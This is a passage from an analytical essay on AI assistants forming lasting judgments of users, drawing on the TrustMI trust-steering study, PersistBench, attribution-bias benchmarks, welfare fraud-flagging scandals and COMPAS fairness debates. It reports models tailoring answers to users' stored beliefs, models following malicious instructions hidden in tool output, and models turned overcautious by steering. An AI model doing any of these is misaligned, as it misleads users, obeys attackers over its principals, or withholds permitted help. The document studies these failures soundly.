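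Few of the details that assistants carried over from earlier conversations were wrong. When a detail was wrong, users often did not correct it, the summary recorded it again, and the model predicted it at the next check. The eight real people in Kaneko and colleagues' pilot also left most of the assistant's assumptions uncorrected.

In runs where the simulated users avoided stating personal facts, their refusal to discuss a subject moved the model's next prediction towards the more sensitive answer, such as having no health insurance. This made predictions about insurance more accurate for users without it and less accurate for users who had it.

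These attributes are demographic. Moral traits may not work the same way, and it would be bad if they did. If an assistant asks Robin why the former partner's messages matter so much, and Robin says it's none of the assistant's business, Robin may be hiding a plan to stalk someone or may just be embarrassed.

### Trust as a setting inside the model

A model can also trust what a user says more or less without writing anything down. Holmov and colleagues had already changed how often a model refused requests by editing its internal estimate of the user's intent. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) did something similar with trust.

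They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. An assistant shows it by acting on a claim that it can't check. Following a 1995 model of trust in organisations, they consider three grounds for trusting someone:

- Ability is whether the user is competent in the matter at hand.
- Benevolence is whether the user means well towards the people affected.
- Integrity is whether the user keeps to principles that the assistant should respect.

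Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 conversations to cover these grounds, each with two possible final replies. Both replies help with the request, but only one relies on the user's word. In one conversation, a user wants a reference for a young person they mentored, and mentions that he handled a garden's seed funding honestly. The trusting reply offers to emphasise his integrity. The other offers to describe his gardening skills and his experience with the funding, but leaves out his honesty, for which the assistant has only the user's word.

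The researchers used 1,800 of these pairs to find a direction for trust inside each of six models, which came from the Qwen, Olmo and Llama families. At every layer *ℓ* of a model, they learned a list of numbers, *v*, to add to the hidden state, *h*:

h_ℓ ← h_ℓ + α v_ℓ.

*v* was trained so that adding it made the trusting reply more likely and subtracting it made the distrustful reply more likely. The strength, *α*, ran from −2 to +2, and the model's weights stayed the same. On the 200 remaining conversations, another model judged all six models to be more trusting when *α* was raised and less trusting when it was lowered. Its judgments matched a human check on 78% of 60 sampled comparisons.

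The effect carried over to more serious tasks. Setting *α* to −2 cut Llama-3.1-70B's score for carrying out harmful requests from 25.5% to 11.2%. Qwen3.5-27B followed malicious instructions hidden in the output of its software tools in 7.1% of attacks, down from 33.6%. At −1, most models remained nearly as useful on harmless tasks, but −2 made some overcautious.

Researchers can change how much these models rely on claims the models can't check by turning something inside them up or down. This doesn't show that a model forms a lasting opinion of anyone, because the researchers added the same numbers whoever the user was, and the effect ended when they stopped. Some of the effect also wasn't about users. The protection against hidden instructions came from lowering trust in the tools' output, and it disappeared when the researchers lowered trust only in the user's messages.

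"Integrity" also covers less here than in ordinary speech. The test conversations include users whose figures don't add up, who overrule the assistant's correction, or who give a wrong date. A bookkeeper would double-check the next number from a client like that without concluding that the client was a liar. TrustMI similarly adjusts something closer to caution about a claim than to a judgment of a person.

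Lasnier and colleagues suggest setting the level of trust, *α*, separately for each source, for example high for a verified user and low for web pages. If a provider stored a value of *α* for every account and lowered it after bad behaviour, the lower value would apply in all of that user's later conversations. Robin could ask to see everything in the assistant's memory and find nothing about it, because it would be stored as a number and not as text.

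### Whether models share the attribution error

Models learn from human writing, so they might have picked up the attribution error too. The evidence on this is patchy.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using pairs of management decisions that differed in one detail. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, GPT-4o scored 0.18 for the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's behavior by their character rather than their circumstances. It scored 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. The attribution error was fairly mild in GPT-4o, but that model is now several generations old.

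Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave models short descriptions of people who had succeeded or failed at something, such as a maths competition. The model had to choose effort, ability, the difficulty of the task or luck as the explanation. From the probability *p* that the model gave each option, the researchers calculated

d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck).

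A positive *d* means that the model attributes the outcome to the person rather than the circumstances, and a negative *d* means the reverse. Of the three main models, Aya Expanse 8B leaned towards difficulty and luck as explanations, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B relied most on effort. When a second person also failed in the same scenario, all three tended to blame the person more than before. The answers also varied with the person's gender, race, religion and nationality.

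None of this shows that the models were wrong. The descriptions leave out the circumstances, so there is no correct explanation to compare theirs with. Failing an exam also isn't a moral failing, so a model that judges people harshly for it could still judge them fairly for lying.

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to moral judgment. They asked 32 models 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame, based on classic psychology scenarios or stories posted online. In one scenario, a general orders a strike on one of two abandoned buildings during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose which. The platoon leader knows that cleaners are in one of them and picks it anyway. The model rates how much blame each person deserves as "no", "low", "medium" or "high".

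Two psychology experts answered the same questions, and the researchers kept only those on which the experts agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched the experts 58% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. This measure is strict, since "medium" counts as wrong if the experts said "high". Grok-4.3 did somewhat better at ranking the people in a scenario from most to least blameworthy. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.63 with the experts' rankings.

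A model that reads chat logs has a harder task because the logs, unlike the military scenario, rarely include what each person knew and who gave the orders.

Yu and colleagues also looked inside five small models for the considerations people use when assigning blame. They could easily detect two of these in most of the models: whether the person acted deliberately and whether the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Strengthening or weakening either one shifted the models' judgments as theories of human blame predict. The results were less consistent for whether the person acted freely, and weakest for whether the person could have prevented the outcome.

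One might expect that pattern from a model prone to the attribution error, because situations usually excuse people through pressure or lack of control. It's only a hint, though, because the largest of the five models had 8 billion parameters and Yu and colleagues weren't testing for the error. A more direct test would be to give models the kind of essays Jones and Harris gave their students.

### Notes used where they do not belong

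Even an accurate note about a user can do harm if the model uses it in the wrong conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues used PersistBench to test how 18 models handle a new question when they have stored memories about the user.

In 200 of the test cases, some of the memories came from a different part of the user's life and were irrelevant to the question. These memories distorted the median model's answers in 53% of cases, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3-235B. In another 200 cases, the memories recorded the user's beliefs or self-image, and the question called for an objective answer. The median failure rate in these cases was 97.8%, mostly because models gave answers that fitted the user's existing views.

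These rates would be much lower in everyday use. The researchers used an automated search to find cases that made models fail. They also gave each model three attempts at each case and counted any failed attempt as a failure for the whole case, so a 53% failure rate across cases means that between 22% and 53% of single answers failed. When they replaced the memories with randomly chosen ones from other cases, failures became 2 to 12 times rarer.

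How the models failed is more relevant to judgments of character than how often they failed. Most often, they failed when a broad theme seemed to connect the memory with the question, and few themes are broader than a moral trait. A memory that a user is vegetarian has no obvious connection with a dispute over a deposit, but a memory that the user is dishonest would seem relevant to any letter, excuse or request for help they wrote.

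Models also applied facts about the user to other people. If Robin asked for help answering a message from Robin's sister's landlord, a model that had recorded Robin as "controlling" might write as though the sister were the difficult one.

Filtering out irrelevant memories helps, but it can also lead models to underuse helpful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only memories whose wording was sufficiently similar to the question, the strictest setting eliminated the distortion but raised failures to make full use of helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Having a second model choose the memories was a better compromise. It reduced the distortion from 50% to 31% of cases, while these failures rose from 19% to 27%. Either filter might struggle to exclude a word like "dishonest", because it seems relevant to everything.

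PersistBench did not include stored judgments about users, so it can't show how much weight a model would give them. Models that defer so readily to notes about a user's beliefs might well defer to notes about the user's character too.

### What a direct test would involve

None of these studies measures how accurately assistants judge the moral character of real users over time. MirageBench and the census simulation used invented people and asked about ordinary facts. TrustMI changed how much a model trusted its user without assessing whether the user deserved that trust, and the blame benchmark covered single acts in stories. Premise 3 could still be true, but these results don't give providers a reason to rely on it.

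Researchers could directly test whether a model can judge users' honesty from their conversations. They could recruit people who agree to share several months of conversations, then measure their honesty in other ways. These might include games in which a participant can win money by lying, as in the experiments that Heck and colleagues reanalysed, and ratings from people who know the participant well. The researchers would have to record the model's judgments before comparing them with those measures.

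A study of whether a model's character judgments predict users' later behaviour would also need a fair comparison. Most people fall somewhere in the middle on honesty, so a model that described everyone as "mostly honest" would look accurate without distinguishing between them. The researchers should also give a second model only the dated event records and ask it to predict the same behaviour. If its predictions were just as accurate, the character judgments would have added nothing, even if they were true.

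## False positives: what fraud scoring shows

Even a model that passed such a test would sometimes be wrong about people. Premise 4 is that these errors are few and mild enough to tolerate, and not concentrated on particular groups. AI providers have published little about how accurate their flags prove to be over the years. But governments and banks have long used software to flag people for suspected fraud, and courts and official inquiries have examined some of the results in detail.

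### From an error rate to a number of people

As in the earlier example of 1,000 users, precision depends on how common the harm is as well as on the system. If 1 in 10,000 of 100 million users is dangerous, meaning that they will cause some stated harm, there are 10,000 dangerous users. A system with 90% recall flags 9,000 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 99,990 of the 99,990,000 harmless users. Its precision is 9,000/108,990, or about 8%.

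To see where the trouble comes from, let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Among N users, the system flags Nbr dangerous ones and N(1 − b)f harmless ones. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones cancels out N:

correct flags / wrong flags = (r/f) × (b/(1 − b)).

The first factor depends on the system and the second on the population. Here r/f is 900, so a flag multiplies the odds that a user is dangerous by 900. That's a very informative flag. But the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so there are still about 11 wrong flags for each correct one. The same system looks excellent or useless depending on how common the harm is:

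| Dangerous users | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 900,000 | 99,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% |

Catching every dangerous user would hardly help. With 1 in 10,000 dangerous, perfect recall raises precision from 8% to 9%. To make even half the flags correct, the provider would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11,000. (OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor, on a deliberately hard test, was right in about a quarter of its flags on responses.)

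The usual answer is to have people check the flags. If reviewers cleared 95% of the harmless users who were flagged and kept 90% of the dangerous ones, 8,100 correct flags and about 5,000 wrong ones would remain, and precision would rise to 62%. That is a big improvement, but it requires reviewing nearly 109,000 cases. It also depends on reviewers having information the software lacked, because a reviewer who applies the same rule to the same alarming sentence will mostly repeat the software's mistakes.

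### Flags that never expire

Those figures describe one pass over the users. A persistent judgment lasts, so the errors of each pass add to those of the last.

Suppose a harmless user has a 0.1% chance of a false flag each month. The chance of avoiding one for 60 months is 0.999⁶⁰, or 94.2%, so about 5.8% of harmless users, or 5.8 million out of 100 million, are flagged within five years. If the 10,000 dangerous users stay the same throughout and the system eventually flags all of them, only about 1 flagged user in 580 is dangerous. If flags lapsed after three months, about 300,000 harmless users would have one at any given time.

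This calculation assumes that every harmless user runs the same risk and that each month is independent of the others. Neither assumption holds for real false alarms. Ines, who tests the security of a hospital's servers, sets off a monitor because of her job, so she is more likely than most harmless users to be flagged this month and again next month.

Suppose instead that all the false flags fall on 1% of harmless users, whose jobs or hobbies give them a 10% chance of a flag each month. The average across all harmless users is still 0.1% a month. After five years, nearly everyone in that 1% has at least one flag, and they have six on average. The share of all harmless users with a flag is about 1%, rather than 5.8%.

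The difference matters most to a provider that waits for repeated flags before acting. If false flags were independent, about 3,300 harmless users would collect three or more in five years, and a provider could reasonably treat three flags as strong evidence. When the same habits keep causing false flags, the number is about 950,000. Each new flag on one of these users seems to confirm the earlier ones, but it only detects the same innocent habit again.

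### Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how it worked:

1. MiDAS compared people's benefits with the wages their employers had reported. If an employer gave only a total for the quarter, MiDAS spread it evenly over 13 weeks.
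2. If wages and benefits seemed to overlap, MiDAS flagged the claim and sent a questionnaire to the claimant's postal address or online account. It went back six years, so some of these people had stopped claiming long before.
3. The questionnaire asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. The second question offered eight answers.
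4. If no reply came within 10 or 14 days, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. It did the same for anyone who chose "I needed the money", or who answered that somebody else had filed the claim or the fortnightly report, even if they had denied any intent.
5. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest of 1% a month. If the claimant didn't pay, it took tax refunds and then wages.

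The first step could create an overlap between earnings and benefits where none existed. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other nine weeks would appear to have earned $400 in each of the 13 weeks.

That was an error in the flag. The decision in step 4 to treat the flag as guilt was much worse. Michigan law required an intentional misrepresentation, and MiDAS had no way to determine a claimant's intent. A claimant might have failed to reply because they had something to hide or because they had moved house.

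The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had resolved and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the count as 20,965 of 22,427 cases.

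A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was honest. The reviewers overturned every finding that rested only on a missing reply, and a few of those claimants may well have been cheating. But according to the agency, most of the reversals involved people who had been overpaid without meaning to defraud anyone, so MiDAS had often detected a real overpayment and wrongly classified it as fraud.

The investigators' lower reversal rate suggests that human review helped, though clearly not enough, but they may have received different kinds of cases from the computer. According to the court order, staff could make fraud findings themselves using the same decision rules as the software. A contractor had recommended automation partly because staff considered fraud findings too harsh on claimants and were reluctant to make them, but that reluctance was probably worth keeping.

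The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. In September it read what he had sent, found that he had been entitled to his benefits, declared its decisions "null and void", and returned the money.

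Others waited much longer. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the agency said about 40,000 people were wrongly accused because of computer errors, but only some of them qualified for a share of the settlement. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the agency stopped making fraud findings automatically.

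In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled against the claimants in a related suit, holding two of the agency's supervisors immune (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal months or years before they lost any money. Even though people could appeal MiDAS's findings, tens of thousands of bad ones stood until the agency reviewed them itself.

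### Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a similar mistake with annual incomes. The government compared what people on benefits had declared each fortnight with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If the totals differed and the person didn't explain why, the system averaged the employer's figure across the period, compared it with the declared income, and issued a debt notice.

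Averaging works for someone with a steady wage, but Austaxpolicy reports that very few people who had earnings while on the main benefits involved had a stable income all year. Casual work that produced a discrepancy one year would produce another the next, so the independence assumption failed here too.

The data matching predated the new scheme and had worked tolerably well for deciding whom to investigate. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman reports that it found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year (Glenn, 2017). Staff investigated about 20,000 of the highest-risk cases and could get wage details from employers. Under the new scheme, the department planned 783,000 interventions in one year, and recipients had to find the payslips themselves.

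The department moved from reviewing the cases most likely to involve an overpayment to reviewing all the others, where overpayments were presumably less common. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the official inquiry, similarly said in its overview (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023) that the 20,000 files already reviewed each year had probably yielded most of the money. At the same time, the department began to treat a discrepancy as sufficient grounds for a debt, when previously it had been a reason to open a file. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had been through the online system had debts based on averaging.

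The scheme also added a 10% penalty, which the department called a recovery fee. Charging it implied that the person had failed to report a change in income. The department seems to have assumed this, which the commission called extraordinary. The commission also found that the actual level of welfare fraud was tiny.

Robodebt's error rate is hard to measure. Glenn reported that about 20% of contacts ended with no debt, but objected to calling this an error rate because the old manual process had produced a similar figure. The other 80% were not necessarily correct, because someone who never got the letter ended up with a debt and so counted as a success.

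According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of the 433,000 did owe something, so not all of them had been paid correctly. The judge noted many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the settlement covers people who became mentally ill after such a death.

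Individual appeals did little to stop it. Members of the appeals tribunal repeatedly set debts aside because averaging alone did not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases and kept averaging income for everyone else. It stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, shortly before a court challenge succeeded. In June 2026 the court approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million, on top of an earlier A$112 million. The last payments are due in July 2028.

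MiDAS and Robodebt both followed fixed rules. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a system of business rules" that could not depart from defined actions. A language model would improve on this if it took a casual worker's explanation into account. But it could also write a fluent reason for a wrong conclusion, which an official might find harder to question than Robodebt's averaged income figures.

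### The Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office, which pays the benefit, used a risk score to choose which applications staff would check. From 2013, a model that had learned from past cases rated the risk that an application was wrong, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these staff did not learn why an application had scored highly. Expecting a problem without knowing what it is can lead a reviewer to find one where none exists. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, so error rates probably differed between citizens and non-citizens.

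An honest parent with a high score should have had to spend only an hour gathering receipts, but could end up repaying a full year's benefit. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the office could reclaim the entire benefit for the year. In a hypothetical case, a parent who had received €10,000 and was €300 short on their own contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this practice until October 2019.

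The office also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. This claim about the parents' state of mind again caused much of the harm, and the office often had little evidence for it beyond the debt.

The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned in January 2021 and promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. Since then it has recognised tens of thousands of them as victims. That number can't be used to calculate the model's precision, because many cases began in other ways, including investigations of whole childcare agencies and their customers. A more accurate model would have spared some families the check, but the rest would still have been subject to the rule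 that they repay everything.

The tax office also kept a list of people it suspected of fraud, known by its Dutch initials as FSV, which is closer to a persistent judgment of character. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the list held records on about 270,000 people, some of whom did not know they were on it, and that the office kept entries for longer than it was allowed to. The office could refuse someone a repayment plan for an unrelated tax debt because they were on the list. The authority fined the tax office €3.7 million in 2022.

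### When a wrong flag is cheap

Banks also often flag innocent people. *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge, Kanter et al., 2018) cites an estimate that only one in five card payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent, and that one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the past year. On precision alone, one in five is little better than MiDAS.

Yet hardly anybody considers these false positives a scandal. When a bank blocks your payment in a foreign shop, it texts to ask whether you made it. You reply yes, try again, and complete the purchase. You learn about the flag within seconds and know whether the payment was yours. The bank also has a reason to resolve the question quickly, since it earns money when the card works. Its suspicion concerns a payment, and it mostly suspects that somebody else has your card, which would make you the victim.

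Banks sometimes close accounts on suspicion of fraud, and a customer who can't get an explanation may then struggle to open another. This is much more like the Dutch list, and people complain about it for that reason.

The contrast suggests that the acceptable number of wrong flags depends on what follows from them. A simple rule makes this exact. Let p be the probability that a user is dangerous, C_FP the cost of acting against a harmless user, and C_FN the cost of doing nothing about a dangerous one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pC_FN. So it makes sense to act when

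p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a wrongly blocked payment causes €5 worth of annoyance and a missed fraud costs €200, blocking a payment is worthwhile when the probability of fraud is above 5/205, or about 2.4%. A bank whose flags are right 20% of the time has a hit rate well above that threshold.

In Michigan, someone honestly overpaid by $2,000 could face a penalty of $8,000 on top of repaying the money. If missing a real fraud cost the state $2,000, a fraud finding was justified only when the probability of fraud was above 8,000/10,000, or 80%. Only 15% of the computer's findings survived the review. A missed fraud might cost more than $2,000 because penalties deter other people, but it would have to cost about $45,000 per case to bring the threshold down to 15%.

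### Whether a mild response justifies a low threshold

A defender of character judgments can use the same rule to argue that an assistant may act on weak evidence, because its mistakes do little harm. Unlike a fraud system that seizes tax refunds, an assistant might only answer a little more carefully, leave out a detail or ask what the request is for.

This is right for a single answer. Suppose a needlessly careful answer causes a harmless user 1 unit of annoyance, and the harm it could prevent is 1,000 units. The threshold for giving that answer is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the 8% flag from the first example easily justifies it. If a ban could prevent the same harm but would cause a harmless user 500 units of harm, the threshold is 33%, and the flag would not justify it.

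A lasting judgment, however, affects far more than one answer. Someone who has 20 conversations a month has 1,200 in five years. If each one adds 1 unit to C_FP, the total is 1,200 and the threshold rises to 1,200/2,200, or 55%. The 8% flag is now far below the threshold, although each response is as mild as before.

Most of those careful answers would also achieve nothing. C_FN should include only the harm that the response prevents, and being guarded with Robin about soup or a landlord's deposit doesn't protect a former partner's phone. If the assistant is careful only where the earlier event is relevant, perhaps in 10 of the 1,200 conversations, C_FP falls to 10 and the threshold to about 1%, so the flag passes again. A low threshold therefore needs a response that is both mild and narrow. The assistant can identify the relevant conversations from a record of the event involving the phone,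 but not from the label "controlling and dishonest".

When C_FN is very large, as with a mass killing, the threshold is close to zero. Once the threshold drops below the base rate, here 1 in 10,000, the rule is to give everyone the careful answer, flagged or not. That's a sensible way to treat questions about nerve agents, and it doesn't require a file on anyone. Personal suspicion is useful only for harms whose threshold falls between an ordinary user's risk and a flagged user's.

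The rule also needs an accurate p. If nobody has checked a model against outcomes, its score of 5% could mean a true probability of 5% or 0.05%, and with low thresholds that difference determines whether acting is justified. The response also has to stay mild. The Dutch tax office's list began as a record of possible fraud, and other staff then used it to decide who could pay in instalments. A provider that stores "possibly dishonest" so that an assistant can be a bit more careful will find it hard to stop that entry from influencing a decision to ban the user.

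### How scrutiny produces more flags

Extra scrutiny can also make a wrong flag look right. Suppose a provider closely reviews 1% of sessions from ordinary accounts and every session from flagged ones. Two harmless users, one of them flagged, each have 200 sessions a year, and 2% of their sessions would look suspicious to a close reviewer. The provider reviews two of the ordinary user's sessions a year and can expect to find a suspicious one about once in 25 years. It reviews all 200 of the flagged user's sessions and can expect to find four suspicious ones a year.

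After a year, the flagged user has a long file and the other user has none, even though they behaved identically. If the provider then checks whether its flags predict trouble, it will find 100 times as many recorded incidents among flagged users. A model trained on those files would learn the same association.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) modeled police patrols mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. If a force sends officers where it has recorded the most crime, and records mainly what those officers find, a district with slightly more crime than another can end up with nearly all the patrols. The records then greatly exaggerate the difference between the two districts.

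An assistant can add to the loop by refusing requests. A user who gets a refusal will often rephrase the request and try again, and repeated attempts look like evasion. The more readily the assistant refuses flagged users, the more of these attempts it will record. Penalties can build up in a similar way. In Michigan, a previous finding of intentional misrepresentation doubled the penalty for a later one involving less than $500, even if the earlier finding was an uncorrected mistake.

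Providers can break the loop, though doing so has drawbacks. They can review a random sample of ordinary accounts as closely as the flagged ones, using reviewers who don't know which accounts were flagged, and compare the rates. They can divide the number of suspicious sessions by the number of sessions reviewed, which would give both users in the example the same 2% rate. They can also let a flag expire on a fixed date unless there is new activity that would get an ordinary account flagged.

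## Fairness between groups: what criminal risk assessment shows

Premise 4 also requires that the errors don't fall mainly on particular groups of people. Americans have argued for a decade about whether this happens with software that estimates a criminal defendant's chance of being arrested again. The dispute was hard to settle because both sides' figures were correct.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk assessment tool from Northpointe, a company now called Equivant. After an arrest, the defendant answers 137 questions, none of which is about race. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, one question is whether the defendant's parents have ever been sent to jail or prison, and another is how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs.

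The software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. The best-known score estimates the risk of recidivism, which Northpointe defined as a new offence within two years. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "Low", 5 to 7 "Medium" and 8 to 10 "High". A judge who reads "High" next to a name may take it as a description of the person rather than an estimate of their risk of reoffending within two years. Courts use the scores in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole.

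In 2016, journalists compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts both Medium and High scores as "higher risk":

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Not arrested again, but rated higher risk (false-positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
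| Arrested again, but rated low risk (miss rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Higher-risk ratings that a new arrest followed (precision) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

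Northpointe pointed to the last row of the table, which showed that a higher-risk score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups, so a judge could interpret the score the same way for either group. Other researchers found that rearrest rates were also roughly equal between the groups at each score from 1 to 10. ProPublica replied that judges are Northpointe's customers, and that things look very different to a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal.

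The two sides were answering different questions. A judge wants to know how likely a defendant with a given score is to be arrested again, while a defendant who will stay out of trouble wants to know how likely they are to get a bad score.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a flaw in how the journalists had assembled the dataset. The flaw inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the base rates in the table are too high, but it had little effect on the false-positive rates. Criminal records don't fully explain the gap either. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7.

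### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova also showed that a gap of this kind is unavoidable when a tool is equally precise for two groups with different base rates. For any group,

FPR = (p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV)/PPV) × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the group's base rate, and FPR is its false-positive rate. PPV, or positive predictive value, is another name for precision. FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of people with the property whom the tool misses, so 1 − FNR is recall.

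This is the earlier formula for precision, rearranged, so it holds however the tool works.

Suppose the precision is 0.6 and the miss rate 0.4 in both groups, and each group has 1,000 people:

| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who will be arrested again | 200 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 120 | 240 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 160 |
| People who will not be arrested again | 800 | 600 |
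| False-positive rate | 10% | 27% |

The second group gets twice as many wrong flags, even though it has fewer harmless people. The formula doesn't contain race or any other fact about the group except its base rate.

A designer who wants the second group's false-positive rate to be 10% as well must accept either a higher miss rate in that group or unequal precision. Keeping the precision at 60% would mean flagging only 90 of the 400 people who will be arrested again, and missing 77.5% of them instead of 40%. Chouldechova calculated that with COMPAS, the miss rate for Black defendants would have had to rise to about 70%. If both groups instead have a false-positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 40%, precision is 60% in the first group and 80% in the second, so a flag on someone in the first group is twice as likely to be wrong. Chouldechova suggests that accepting unequal precision may be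 better, at least in some cases.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group who get a score of 30%, 30% turn out to have the property, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the property get the same average score in both groups.
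- Balance for the positive class: people with the property get the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the two groups have the same base rate. To see why, let x be the average score of people without the property and y the average score of people with it. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so

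py + (1 − p)x = p, which means (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

Two groups with different values of p can both satisfy this only if x = 0 and y = 1, meaning that prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

The theorem applies to human judgment as well as software, so a provider can't avoid it by handing the decision to a moderator. It also applies to rare harms, though fewer honest users are then wrongly flagged. Suppose that 0.1% of a provider's older users and 0.2% of its younger ones commit payment fraud, and that precision and the miss rate are as above. The provider would then flag 0.08% of honest younger users and 0.04% of honest older ones. The rate for younger users is twice as high, but both rates are low. Whether the gap matters depends on what happens to the people flagged.

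With "dishonest", which has no correct answers to check against, the provider couldn't even work out which of the conditions it was violating.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) suggests that the impossibility results mainly reveal conflicts between flawed definitions of fairness, and do not prove that every score is unfair to somebody, as they can seem to.

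The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He imagines that everyone receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. No method could do better than predicting heads whenever the label is above 0.5, and this method ignores which room each person is in.

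In Room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In Room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land as the labels predict, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The error rates differ even though the base rates are equal, because Room B has more coins that are hard to predict. But nobody has been treated unfairly. Hedden checks eleven proposed criteria of fairness against the example, and the method meets only one, calibration within groups. Since the method is perfectly fair, the other ten can't be requirements of fairness. Hedden accepts that violating them can still be evidence of a problem, such as a tool relying on race or on a stand-in for it.

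Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the coin example leaves out what makes real predictions troubling. In the example, each person's score depends only on that person's own coin. No one can release a defendant a thousand times and count the arrests, so COMPAS uses what happened to other people who gave similar answers. Viganò and colleagues argue that this practice is in tension with some claim people have to be treated as individuals. They conclude that fairness may therefore require equal error rates in such predictions, even though it doesn't for coins.

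The reply doesn't prove that error rates must be equal, but it limits what the coin example can prove. It also applies to character judgments. Robin's request in March is a fact about Robin, but to get from that request to "controlling and dishonest", a model relies on what it has learned about other people who write such things. Robin is therefore in the same position as the defendant.

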